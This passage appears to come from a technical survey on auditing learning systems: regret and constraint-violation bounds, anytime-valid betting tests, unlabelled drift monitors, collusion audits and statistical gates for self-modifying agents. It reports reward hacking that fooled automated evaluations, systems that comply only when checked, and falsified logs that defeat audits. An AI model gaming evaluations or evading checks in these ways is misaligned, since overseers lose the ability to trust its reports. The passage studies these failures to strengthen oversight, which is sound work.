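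*Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) similarly criticizes regret bounds because they do not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones. The bounds also grow with the length of the run, so they permit infinitely many mistakes. The paper proposes Uniform-PAC, a guarantee that limits the number of mistakes larger than $\varepsilon$ for every $\varepsilon$ at once. Mistakes above any given size must therefore stop eventually, but the auditor still doesn't know whether the last one has already happened.

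### Looking before the end of the run

A fixed-horizon theorem that bounds terminal violation may give no information about the middle of the run. A controller that overspends by 5 units a day for six months and underspends by 5 a day for the next six ends the year with a balanced budget, but an auditor in June finds a large deficit. Cumulative hard violation never decreases, so a bound on its final value also covers every earlier round, though it may be much too large to be useful early on.

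The anytime algorithm of Sarkar and Sinha has a separate bound for every round $t$. It applies an exponential penalty $e^{\lambda_t Q(t)}-1$ to the stored total violation $Q(t)$, but replaces the fixed $\lambda = 1/(2\sqrt T)$ with a $\lambda_t$ that shrinks slightly faster than $1/\sqrt t$. By itself, a smaller $\lambda_t$ would reduce the penalty for past violations, and the proof requires that this penalty never fall. The algorithm therefore multiplies the stored total by $\lambda_{t-1}/\lambda_t$ in every round before adding that round's rescaled violation, which keeps $\lambda_t Q(t)$ from falling. This makes the stored total larger than the real one, and by round 100 a violation from the first round counts in it at about 64 times its original weight.

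The new bound has the better rate at early rounds, but its constants are worse. With a Lipschitz constant and diameter of 1, it is

$$8\sqrt t\,\sqrt{\ln t+1}\,\big(\ln(\ln t+1)+1\big)\ln(4t).$$

After a million rounds, the bound on the violation is about 1.7 million. This is more than the largest possible violation, so the bound is uninformative. It first drops below that maximum after about 4.1 million rounds, or 470 years of hourly decisions.

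The usual alternative is to restart a fixed-horizon algorithm with horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. Adding up the exponential penalty's bounds for these phases gives a much tighter bound of about 127,000 after a million rounds. Sarkar and Sinha object that restarts perform poorly in practice because the learner discards what it has learned. Violations it had learned to avoid can therefore return after every restart. An auditor may have to choose between a learner with a tighter proven bound and one that performs better in practice.

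### One run instead of the average

A bound on the expected violation does not rule out a very large violation in a single run. If 100 factories use the same controller, 99 may have no violation and one may have a violation of 10,000. The average is then 100, far below the violation at that one factory.

If the expected violation is $E$, Markov's inequality implies that the violation in a single run exceeds $E/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. With $E = 100$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is 10,000, as in the example, so the inequality cannot be improved without further information.

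*Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* shows where the difficulty arises for an ordinary primal-dual method with random constraints. Its proof splits the signed total of each constraint into two parts:

- The difference between each observed constraint value and its expected value given the past. These differences tend to cancel, so a standard inequality limits their sum at a cost of only $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$.
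- The sum of those expected values. This depends on the learner's choices, which respond through the price to earlier random events. The proof controls this sum only on average over runs and then applies Markov's inequality.

The resulting bound on terminal violation contains the term $\sqrt T/(\zeta\delta)$, where $\zeta$ is the margin in Slater's condition and $\delta$ is one of the theorem's three failure probabilities. To be 99 per cent sure that none of the failures occurs, a designer who divides the risk equally must set each probability to 1/300, which makes the term $300\sqrt T/\zeta$. Replacing $1/\delta$ with $\log(1/\delta)$ would require a bound on the learner's behaviour along each possible run, and the paper leaves this open for its method. The earlier algorithm for random constraints that works without Slater's condition avoids the factor $1/\delta$.

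The online CMDP bounds on hard violation also hold with high probability, but the total violation is computed from each policy's expected cost. So an unlucky episode can go far over the limit under a policy that counts as safe. An auditor cannot recover the policy's expected cost from the logged cost of that episode without repeated trials or a model.

### Guarantees for the current action

*Policy Certificates* (2018) proposes a guarantee for the policy the learner is about to use. Before each episode, the algorithm uses its data to bound how far the policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends such certificates where auditors need to hold a system accountable for individual decisions, since a user can wait for more data if the bound is too large. A certificate for reward does not establish safety, but an episode's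 expected cost is the same kind of quantity as its expected reward, so a similar bound could cover it, though not the cost actually incurred in that episode.

The learners with safe sets provide per-round safety, which covers each action. If the guarantee for the whole run has a failure probability of 1 per cent, today's action is safe with a probability of at least 99 per cent, calculated before the run begins. The 1 per cent applies to whole runs, not to the share of unsafe rounds within a run. Most runs have no unsafe rounds, but a run in which the confidence set is wrong may have many.

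Guaranteeing safety in every episode requires stronger assumptions and often lowers the reward. Müller and colleagues point out that a learner with no prior knowledge of a CMDP cannot tell that an action is unsafe without trying it at least once, so they claim safety only in most episodes. Efroni and colleagues describe a method by Zheng and Ratliff that keeps every policy safe with high probability, but it has to start with a safe policy and know how actions affect the state. It also needs a CMDP in which no mistake can permanently cut the learner off from other states, which rules out many of the accidents that a safety constraint is supposed to prevent.

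A strict limit takes more learning episodes to meet, even if it applies only to the policy that the learner returns at the end. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives the number of episodes for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps. Up to logarithmic factors, it is of order $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ if the returned policy may exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$, and $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ with a margin of $\zeta$ if it may not exceed the limit at all. The strict version therefore takes $H^2/\zeta^2$ times as many episodes, which is 576 times as many if each episode is a day of 24 hourly steps and $\zeta$ is 1.

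## Testing a changing learner from its records

An auditor who doubts a theorem's assumptions can test the learner's behaviour directly. Recomputing the running balance from the log shows how far the learner has exceeded its long-term limit so far. To judge how likely a violation is in each round, the auditor needs a statistical test that remains valid while the policy changes and allows new data to be checked at any time. A conventional test with a 5 per cent error rate allows only one check, after a fixed number of rounds. If the auditor repeats it every hour, the chance of a false alarm rises well above 5 per cent.

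### Betting against the learner

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, developed tests that work like a series of bets. Suppose the auditor of the factory tolerates a violation probability of at most 1 per cent in each hour. Let $y_t$ be 1 if the log shows a violation in hour $t$, and 0 otherwise. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of $W_0 = 1$ and updates it every hour:

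$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,\big(1 + 10\,(y_t - 0.01)\big).$$

A safe hour multiplies the wealth by 0.9, and a violation multiplies it by 10.9. The auditor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. Two violations in the first 18 hours are enough to trigger the alarm, as are three in the first 42.

To see why false alarms are rare, let $p_t$ be the probability of a violation in hour $t$, given everything that happened before, including the updates that produced the current policy. The hypothesis is that $p_t \le 0.01$ in every hour. If it is true, then

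$$\mathbb{E}[W_t \mid \text{past}] = W_{t-1}\,\big(1 + 10\,(p_t - 0.01)\big) \le W_{t-1},$$

so no bet makes a profit on average. Now suppose the auditor stops betting at the first alarm, or at hour $T$ if there is none. The expected final wealth is still at most 1. If $a$ is the probability of an alarm by hour $T$, the expected final wealth is also at least $20a$, because the wealth is at least 20 after an alarm and never negative otherwise. Therefore $20a \le 1$, and $a$ is at most 5 per cent. Since this holds for every $T$, it also holds for a run of unlimited length.

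The general result is Ville's inequality, from 1939. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Ville called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin, because a gambler who starts with one unit has little chance of winning a casino's entire capital. The proof doesn't use the update rule, so the learner could even choose its next policy after seeing the auditor's current wealth. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same inequality to let the auditor adapt too, by choosing each test case based on earlier results.

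If the true violation rate is 5 per cent, the logarithm of the wealth rises by an average of

$$0.05\ln 10.9 + 0.95\ln 0.9 \approx 0.0193$$

per hour. It has to reach $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$, which takes roughly 155 hours and about eight violations. The delay varies widely, and more than a fifth of runs trigger the alarm within 18 hours. The average is closer to 200 hours, because the last violation usually takes the wealth well past 20.

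A bet of 10 is too large for detecting slightly elevated rates. At a true rate of 4 per cent, the logarithm of the wealth falls on average, so the alarm may never sound. With a bet of 4, by the same estimate, the alarm takes about 73 hours at a rate of 5 per cent and 120 hours at 4 per cent. The auditor can also adjust the bet as data come in, as long as each bet is fixed before its outcome is known.

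A bigger problem is that the test is slow to detect a learner that becomes unsafe late in the run. After 1,000 safe hours, the wealth has shrunk to about $10^{-46}$. If the violation rate then rises to 5 per cent, the test with a bet of 10 needs about 5,600 more hours to detect the change. The auditor can shorten this delay by starting a new bet every hour and giving the one that starts in hour $s$ a share of $1/(s(s+1))$ of the initial wealth. The shares add up to 1, so the proof still applies to the total wealth. The bet that starts in hour 1,001 has a share of about a millionth and must grow 20 million-fold, which takes about 870 hours.

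The absence of an alarm does not show that the learner is safe. To gather evidence of safety, the auditor can bet the opposite way, multiplying the wealth by 1.01 after a safe hour and by 0.01 after a violation. After 302 hours without a violation, the wealth exceeds 20, and the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the average violation probability so far has been below 1 per cent. For a tolerance of one in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 hours without a violation, which is more than three years.

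### Every round or the average

The alarm tests whether the learner stays within the tolerance in every round. A weaker hypothesis is that the average violation probability up to each round stays within it. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) illustrates the difference with a forecaster who is slightly better than a rival on Sundays and much worse on all other days. This forecaster is never better on average, but the stronger hypothesis that the forecaster is never better is false because of the Sundays.

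Suppose the factory's controller has a violation probability of 5 per cent on Sundays and 0.1 per cent on other days. If the log begins on a Monday, its running average never exceeds 0.8 per cent. An auditor who bets 10 every hour will probably never see an alarm. An auditor who bets only on Sundays can expect one after about 155 Sunday hours, or roughly seven Sundays. For the hypothesis about every hour, both auditors have a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent.

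Only the constant bet also has this guarantee for the running average. Dividing each hour's factor by its expected value, $1 + 10(p_t - 0.01)$, gives a fair bet, so Ville's inequality applies. If the average of the $p_t$ is at most 0.01, the average of the expected factors is at most 1. Their product is also at most 1, because the geometric mean of positive numbers never exceeds their arithmetic mean. The auditor's wealth therefore never exceeds the wealth from the fair bet.

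An alarm from the constant bet is evidence that the average rate has been too high, but an alarm from the Sunday bets shows only that some hours were too risky. The same is true of alarms from bets that start late in the run. The factory needs to test the hypothesis about every hour for its breaker, while testing the average may be enough for wear on the transformer.

*A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* (2021) points out that the two hypotheses are equivalent when the rate never changes. Some audits rely on a constant rate. For example, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes an audit that the auditor can check at any time, but its theorem requires a stable average outcome, so it covers a single frozen agent and not one that receives updates.

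### Models that adapt without labels

The betting test requires the auditor to know whether each round was a violation. Many deployed systems do not provide this information. An image classifier, for example, may never receive the correct labels for the images it classifies in use. In test-time adaptation, such a classifier keeps updating itself on the unlabelled images, which can help it work better in new conditions but can also ruin the model without anyone noticing.

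Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, developed an alarm for these systems. They built on a monitor for fixed models that Podkopaev and Ramdas had introduced in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), which requires labels. The new version follows a sequence of updated models $h_1, h_2, \dots$ and tests whether

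$$\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t} R_k(h_k) \;\le\; R_0(h_0) + \epsilon \quad\text{for all } t .$$

Here $R_k(h_k)$ is the expected error of model $k$ on the data it faces, $R_0(h_0)$ is the original model's error on its original data, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerated increase. The hypothesis is about a running average, so individual models may exceed the limit.

The monitor works without labels by flagging predictions in which the model has low confidence. The error rate equals the share of predictions that are flagged, minus the share that are flagged but correct, plus the share that are wrong but not flagged. Without labels, the monitor can measure only the first share. Schirmer and colleagues assume that, averaged over time, the share that are flagged but correct exceeds its level on the original data by no more than the share that are wrong but not flagged. The error rate is then at least the current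 share of flagged predictions minus the original share that were flagged but correct.

For example, suppose the monitor flags 30 per cent of predictions, and on the original data 8 per cent were flagged but correct. The error rate is then at least 22 per cent. If the original model's error was 15 per cent and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the limit is 20 per cent, and the error rate exceeds it. The monitor raises an alarm once it has enough data to rule out chance.

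The updates can also change a model's confidence. One popular method, TENT, trains the model to be less uncertain, so a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer predictions. The monitor therefore recalibrates its threshold for each updated model, using the same 1,000 labelled examples from the original data.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the alarm with four adaptation methods on three datasets: ordinary photographs with and without artificial noise, yearbook portraits from later years than the training data, and more recent satellite images. Under the strongest noise, the alarm went off in fewer than 25 steps for every method. It also went off on the portraits, where the error exceeded the tolerance. It correctly did not go off on the clean photographs or on the satellite images, where the error rose but remained within the tolerance.

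Another experiment used a learning rate so high that the model soon assigned every image to the same class. The alarm went off shortly afterwards, even though it relied on the collapsed model's own confidence. Confidence was less useful for methods that update only the network's last layer. With those methods, the alarm failed under severe noise, and the monitor needed a signal based on the distance between an image's features and the nearest class instead.

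The false-alarm limit in these experiments was 20 per cent, four times the betting test's limit. The guarantee also depends on independent observations and on the assumption about flagged predictions. This assumption held in most of the experiments, but it failed for brief periods early in the satellite data and persistently for the original model without adaptation under the strongest noise. An operator without labels could not have checked whether it held.

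The running average can also delay detection. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent and the models' error is 10 per cent for 900 steps, then 40 per cent. The true average does not reach the limit until 450 steps after the change, so even a perfect monitor of the average could not detect the change sooner. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests a running average, so a long period of low error can hide a recent failure there too.

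### Auditing a seller's regret

Regret is harder to audit than violations because it depends on what would have happened if the learner had acted differently. The most developed method comes from competition policy. Pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, but US courts generally look for an explicit agreement. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, proposed that regulators check whether each seller responds well to the market. A seller fails the check if it keeps its price high when a lower price would earn it more.

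Their measure is calibrated regret, also called swap regret. Ordinary regret compares the seller's profit with that of the best fixed price. Calibrated regret compares it with the best rule $\sigma$ for replacing each price by another, such as charging 0.60 whenever the seller charged 0.66:

$$\max_\sigma \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_t}\big[u_t(\sigma(p)) - u_t(p)\big], \qquad u_t(p) = (p-c)\,x_t(p).$$

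In round $t$, the seller draws a price $p$ from the distribution $\pi_t$. The seller's unit cost is $c$, and the demand at price $p$ is $x_t(p)$.

An example with two sellers shows why ordinary regret is too weak. Their costs are 0.1 and 0.2, and the competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller can recognize customers who would pay at most 0.50 to either seller. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, while the second seller always charges 0.66. No fixed price would have earned the first seller more, so it has no ordinary regret. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so its calibrated regret is positive.

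*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proves that ordinary regret is too weak even if neither seller has private information and demand stays fixed. The proof considers a common type of learner that rarely chooses a price if another would have earned clearly more in total so far. Because this learner follows cumulative totals, a competitor can influence which price it chooses. In the paper's example, the competitor steers it to high prices for a constant fraction of the run. Both sellers earn more than in any equilibrium of the one-round game, yet their average ordinary regret still goes to zero. The guarantees for the constrained learners described earlier also bound only ordinary regret, so they do not rule out this kind of steering.

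A competitor can also lead a seller with low calibrated regret to charge high prices. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* describes a strategy that does this, found by Arunachaleswaran, Collina, Roth and colleagues, which chooses prices at random with fixed probabilities, without reacting to the other seller. In their 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues reply that the competitor would then have high calibrated regret and would itself fail the audit. The audit therefore has to cover every seller. Roth told Quanta Magazine that a seller can have regret simply because it prices badly, which has not historically been illegal.

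### The test and the data it needs

The 2025 version of the audit has five steps:

1. Collect the price distribution, the price drawn and the resulting demand for every round.
2. Estimate the demand at each price the seller might have charged. For the price it did charge, divide the observed demand by the probability of that price. For the others, enter zero.
3. For prices with zero probability, use the estimate for the nearest lower price that had a positive probability. If there is none, assume the maximum demand of 1.
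4. Calculate the calibrated regret for every plausible cost and keep the lowest result.
5. Add a margin for statistical error. The seller passes if the total is at most twice the target regret.

The estimates in the second step are very noisy but correct on average. If the seller chooses a price with a probability of 10 per cent and demand at that price is 0.5, the estimate is 5 in one round out of ten and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.5. The third step relies on demand not rising with price, so demand at a lower price is an upper limit on demand at a higher one. This step makes the estimated regret pessimistic, which puts the burden of proof on the seller. The 2024 version lacked this step and required the seller to give every price a positive probability.

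The theorem guarantees an accurate result with confidence $1-\alpha$ when

$$T \;\ge\; 2\log\!\Big(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\Big)\Big(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\Big)^2\Big(\frac{1}{\underline\pi}+1\Big)^2 ,$$

where $k$ is the number of prices, $\bar p$ the highest price, $r$ the target regret and $\underline\pi$ the smallest positive probability. With ten prices of up to 1, a target of 0.05, a smallest probability of 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, this comes to about 6.8 billion rounds. A seller that set a new price every second would need more than 200 years. If the smallest probability were 1 per cent in every round, even a seller with no regret would fail with fewer than a quarter as many rounds, because the margin for error alone would exceed the threshold. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is large and recommend the method for online markets with very frequent sales.

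A learner with a safety constraint cannot always collect such data. The factory's controller must not try a dangerous draw with 1 per cent probability just so that an auditor can estimate its cost. An audit of violations avoids this conflict because it needs only the constraint value of the action the controller took.

### When the audited company supplies the numbers

The regulator usually doesn't know a seller's true cost, so the audit accepts any cost within a plausible range. Hartline and colleagues showed in 2025 how this can let high prices pass. They ran 100 simulations, each lasting a million rounds, of two sellers that used Q-learning, a simple reinforcement learning method. With true costs of 0.1 and 0.2, the sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55.

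The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller fails if the regulator knows the true cost and passes if the plausible range includes 0.3. Its algorithm used the correct cost and still found prices that looked competitive for a more expensive product, so a seller can pass without lying about its cost, though it could also lie. The regulator can narrow the range by investigating what the product costs to make. If an outside company supplies the algorithm, the regulator could also require that company to log the cost the seller entered.

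In a safety audit, the constraint readings can create the same problem as the unknown cost. The factory's log depends on its power meter and its record of the hourly allowance, and the factory may control both. Suppose the draw exceeds the allowance by between one and four kilowatts in 5 per cent of all hours, but the log overstates the allowance by five kilowatts. The log then contains no violations, so the betting test raises no alarm, and after 302 hours the opposite bet counts as evidence that the controller is safe.

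The auditor therefore needs an independent source, such as the grid operator's record of allowances and a sealed second meter. If independent readings are expensive, the auditor can check a random tenth of the hours and bet only on those. The proof still holds if the controller cannot predict which hours the auditor will check. At a violation rate of 5 per cent, the alarm then takes roughly 1,550 hours to sound instead of 155. If the controller can recognize the checks, it may comply only during them. In 2024, Hartline and colleagues cited the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning of this.

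A simulation in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) shows how much independent outcomes can matter. In it, a developer uses automated evaluations to decide which changes to a language model system to release. At some point, the system starts to score well on them without really improving, a failure called reward hacking. With an audit rate of 40 per cent, a test on the real outcomes detected the onset of reward hacking in 96 per cent of runs. A cheaper monitor that used only the developer's A/B test results detected it in 1.7 per cent.

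The pricing audit also assumes that the seller drew each price from the distribution in the log. Hartline and colleagues suggest that sellers could prove this with cryptography. Similar methods could prevent a factory from changing its meter readings after recording them, but they would not correct an inaccurate meter.

### What logs cannot show

Even a complete and accurate log records only one run. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a seller that secretly tosses a coin before the first round to choose between a competitive algorithm and a collusive one. If the coin selects the competitive one, the log is identical to an honest seller's. They prove that no test of the log can reliably estimate the regret of the whole algorithm, including the coin toss. Their audit therefore covers only what the seller did in that run. Similarly, if a controller could have started with a dangerous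 policy but didn't, an auditor would need to see its code to detect the risk.

Logs also contain no evidence about conditions that never occurred. If the factory's records come from a mild year, the betting test applies only to the violation probabilities in the hours recorded that year. A heatwave could lead the controller to a policy it has never used, and a low average violation probability in the mild year would not limit the probability of a violation under that policy.

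Some harms never appear in the log because the constraint function doesn't include them. For example, a controller could stay within its power allowance by switching off the ventilation in a workshop. Every hour would count as safe, and a longer log would only add evidence that the controller stays within its allowance. To detect the harm, the auditor would have to ask the workers or measure the air quality.

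Finally, the company may replace the update rule. The betting test remains valid because its proof does not depend on the rule, but the favourable evidence collected so far applies only to the old one. If the new rule is unsafe, the test can detect this only after violations have occurred. That may be acceptable when a violation just trips a breaker, but a single violation may destroy a transformer, so the company would have to test the new rule before using it.

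## Approving each update before it takes effect

A company can catch an unsafe update before it causes violations by testing each proposed update and keeping the current version in use until the new one passes. This does not require convex functions or a known class of constraints, so it also suits neural networks and agents built on language models. Some of these agents rewrite their own harness, meaning the prompts, tools and code around the language model.

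Testing an update in advance matters most when a company cannot undo it. *EvoUndo*, a study of agents that modify themselves, reports 197 updates across 600 tasks that made the agent more capable but failed a check of whether the agent could safely reverse them.

### A risk budget for all updates

Every statistical test sometimes approves an update that it should have rejected. If the chance of this error is 5 per cent per test, a learner that proposes 100 unsafe updates will adopt about five of them. The usual solution is to fix a total risk $\delta$ for all updates and give the $n$th update a share $\alpha_n$ of it:

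$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\alpha_n \le \delta .$$

The probability of at least one wrong approval is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, and so at most $\delta$. The tests do not have to be independent, and earlier results may influence later proposals. But each test must keep its stated error rate given everything that happened before it, so the company has to freeze the candidate before collecting the test data.

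The shares $\alpha_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$ add up to $\delta$ over an unlimited number of updates. Suppose the factory sets $\delta$ at 5 per cent and approves a new controller only if a test shows that it breaks the limit in fewer than 1 per cent of trials. If a controller's failure rate is 1 per cent or more, the probability that it completes $m$ trials without a failure is at most $0.99^m$. The $n$th candidate must therefore complete enough trials without a failure that $0.99^m \le \alpha_n$. The last column shows how often a good candidate, with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, would pass.

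| Update | Share of the risk | Clean trials needed | Good candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 348 | 71% |
| 10th | 0.03% | 806 | 45% |
| 100th | 0.0003% | 1,265 | 28% |
| 1,000th | 0.000003% | 1,723 | 18% |

The number of trials grows slowly, by about 458 for every tenfold increase in $n$, but the first hundred updates still need about 107,000 trials in total. At Cursor's fastest pace of one version every five hours, a learner would reach its hundredth update in about three weeks. Rejected candidates also use up shares of the budget, because every test takes one.

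### Certificates of improvement

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are very hard to obtain for complex systems that learn from noisy data. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test and a risk budget. Their system handles each update as follows:

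1. It proposes a candidate and may screen it on development data.
2. It freezes the candidate, the current version, the scoring rule and the test.
3. It reserves the next share of the risk budget.
4. It compares the two versions on fresh data and installs the candidate only if the test passes.
5. It records the share as spent, whatever the result.

The test can use the same kind of betting as the alarm for violations, with bets on the difference between the two scores. The system installs the candidate if the imaginary wealth reaches $1/\alpha_n$. Wu and colleagues prove that the probability of ever installing a candidate that does not improve the average score is at most $\delta$. If the scoring rule and the data distribution stay the same, every installed update is a real improvement with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof also requires that no update can alter the evaluator, the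 test data or the record of the budget.

In a revision from September 2026, Wu and colleagues report a short run with an image classifier. The first candidate, which they had trained further at a lower learning rate, scored 11.7 percentage points higher than the original on development data. In 25,000 fresh draws, the candidate alone was right 3,941 times and the original alone 954 times, so the system installed the candidate. The next candidate gained 0.4 points on development data but won 401 times and lost 405 times in the fresh draws, so the system rejected it.

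The budget had mixed results in their simulations. In one set, when the system relied on screening alone, 76.5 per cent of runs adopted at least one update that was not an improvement. With the budget, none of 2,000 runs did, but they needed about nine times as many comparisons. A plain 5 per cent test for each update also made no errors and needed fewer comparisons than the budget. In another set, the budget lowered the share of runs with a wrong approval from between 3 and 4 per cent to 0.2 per cent or less. Almost all of this reduction came from avoiding updates with no effect, because harmful ones were already rare. When the available improvements were small, the budget also cut the number of good updates approved from about 1.3 per run to 0.3.

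Some older results also lose support under the revision. In one, 25 pairs of training runs showed an average gain of 2.35 percentage points, but a lower confidence bound on the gain was almost 80 points below zero, so Wu and colleagues no longer count the result as a certified improvement.

An agent can overfit by repeatedly choosing updates on the same limited sample, so fresh test data are important. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, therefore require a gain on validation data and cap the complexity of the models the agent can reach. They prove that without such a cap, a series of apparently useful changes can leave the agent unable to learn tasks it could learn before.

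### When an update changes its own test conditions

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) adapts the statistical Gödel machine to language-model agents. The language model stays frozen while the agent proposes changes to its harness. A gate runs the old and new harnesses on the same tasks and calculates a lower confidence bound on the gain. It then subtracts an estimate of how much the change will alter the data the agent encounters. The gate approves the change if the result is no lower than a small negative threshold, so it can approve changes that cause slight losses.

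Sengupta acknowledges that nobody has proved the combination safe. The individual methods have published theorems, but most of these assume that the learner does not influence the data used to test it. Suppose a new controller draws so much power that the grid operator cuts the factory's allowance. The test hours came from before the cut, so they cannot show how the controller will perform afterwards. Sengupta's correction addresses this only if there is a known limit on how strongly a change to the agent affects its data. It is still unknown whether the total risk stays within the budget when the agent both proposes the changes and alters its own conditions.

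In single runs on 52 software tasks, Sengupta's methods raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another. But Sengupta left the gate for harness changes out of these runs because it took too long, so they do not resolve the question either.

*Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that selects training updates for a language model when the program that grades its answers makes mistakes. A certified policy must keep the share of harmful updates among those it admits below a target, and this succeeded in 57 of 60 runs with various kinds of grading error. A certificate for one stage does not cover data from the next, so the method requires a new one whenever the source of the data changes. The risks allotted to the certificates add up to a fixed total.

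### Improvement is not safety

An update can raise the average score and still make dangerous failures more common. Suppose a new controller saves the factory 10 dollars every hour but trips the breaker once in 100 hours, at a cost of 500 dollars. It saves 5 dollars per hour on average, so a test of improvement should approve it, but a test that requires fewer than one trip in 100 hours should reject it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not limit catastrophic losses. To certify safety, the test has to measure violations, as in the table of clean trials. If the factory wants to certify both improvement and safety, it has to divide the risk budget between them.

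Even an average improvement can hide losses on tasks the agent used to perform well. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, use one gate for gains on failed tasks and another for changes on previously successful ones. If an agent fails 20 per cent of its tasks, an update might add 6 points to its overall score through those tasks while changing the score on the others by an average of at most 5 points. The overall gain is then at least

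$$0.06 - 0.8\times 0.05 = 0.02,$$

or 2 points. With allowances for measurement error, Cai and colleagues add up such gains over a series of updates while keeping the total error probability within a budget. Their rule also stops approving updates as the agent approaches a perfect score. With the same 5-point limit and a failure rate of 5 per cent, it can't certify any further gain once the average score reaches about 95 per cent. A rule that measures each candidate's actual losses can go further. But both rules concern average reward, so a rare disaster can still pass.

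Updates that are approved separately can still be unsafe together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one update adds Bob to a group with access to bank accounts, and another adds an account to the agent's memory. Each update is harmless by itself, but together they give Bob access to the account. On three safety benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues tested pairs of updates that were each safe and useful alone, and found 43 pairs that were unsafe together. The unsafe share ranged from 1.5 per cent of such pairs on one benchmark to 18 per cent on another, which had only 11 such pairs. They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe although every smaller combination was safe.

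An approval test therefore has to cover the whole system with all earlier updates installed. Even then, it will miss an interaction that no test case triggers. Zhang and colleagues add a monitor that checks known and suspected interactions while the agent runs. The monitor reduced the failure rate to at most 1.27 per cent and required a safety check for only 20 to 34 per cent of the agent's proposed actions.

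### Limiting how far a policy can move

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, certify risk directly. Instead of rejecting a risky policy, they limit how far it can depart from one that is already acceptable. Their method needs a safe policy $\pi_0$ whose expected loss is at most the user's tolerance $\alpha$, and a log of its actions and their outcomes. The optimized policy $\pi_t$ can come from any training method. The deployed policy caps the ratio between the two at $\beta$:

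$$\pi_t^{(\beta)}(a) \;\propto\; \min\big(\pi_t(a),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a)\big).$$

The deployed policy matches the safe policy when the cap is very low and the optimized policy when it is very high. Suppose the factory's safe policy draws 40 kilowatts in 90 per cent of hours and 60 kilowatts in the rest, while the optimized policy draws 40 kilowatts in 20 per cent of hours and 60 in the rest. With $\beta = 2$, the formula gives both draws a weight of 0.2, so the deployed policy chooses each half the time. Suppose also that a draw of 60 kilowatts would exceed the allowance in a fifth of all hours and a draw of 40 never would. The risk is then 2 per cent for the safe policy, 10 per cent for the deployed one and 16 per cent for the optimized one.

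The controller can estimate these rates from the safe policy's log. For $\beta = 2$, each logged hour at 60 kilowatts counts five times, because the deployed policy chooses that draw five times as often as the safe policy. Each hour at 40 kilowatts counts 0.56 times. As a precaution, the method adds an imaginary observation with the largest possible loss and the largest weight. This raises the risk estimate from 10 to 10.4 per cent with 1,000 logged hours, and to 14 per cent with 100, so a shorter log keeps the policy closer to the safe one.

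The method starts with the lowest cap and raises it until the estimated risk would exceed the tolerance. If it instead looked at every cap and chose the highest with an acceptable estimate, it would tend to select one whose risk the log happened to understate. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss in round $t$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[L_t] \le \alpha + \max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\epsilon ,$$

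where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\epsilon$ measures how much the cap depends on any single observation. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the bound is 14.5 per cent, so the limit is close to the user's tolerance only if the choice of cap is stable. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which take too much computation in practice, and Prinster and colleagues approximate them.

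This guarantee holds on average over possible logs and situations, and it doesn't establish that a particular action is safe. As with Khezeli and Bitar's rule, the risk also recurs every round, so violations can add up over a year even if $\epsilon$ is zero. The safe-set methods described earlier limit the probability of any violation during the whole run, but they require much more knowledge of the constraint. Conformal policy control requires a stable distribution of situations, so the company may have to recalibrate it after a change in, for example, the weather or the grid operator's rules.

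Prinster and colleagues tested the method on three datasets where a program chose which examples to learn from. The method kept violations at the target of 20 per cent while the program's predictions improved. They also used it with a small language model that proposed sequences for an artificial biomolecular design task. Without control, more than 80 per cent of the proposals were soon infeasible. With control, the rate followed the chosen tolerance, and tolerances above 60 per cent led to slightly better designs because the program wasted fewer trials. This is good evidence that the method can adjust risk in a large space of actions. It is weaker evidence about dangerous systems, because an infeasible sequence only wasted a trial and a factory could not accept a tolerance of 60 per cent.

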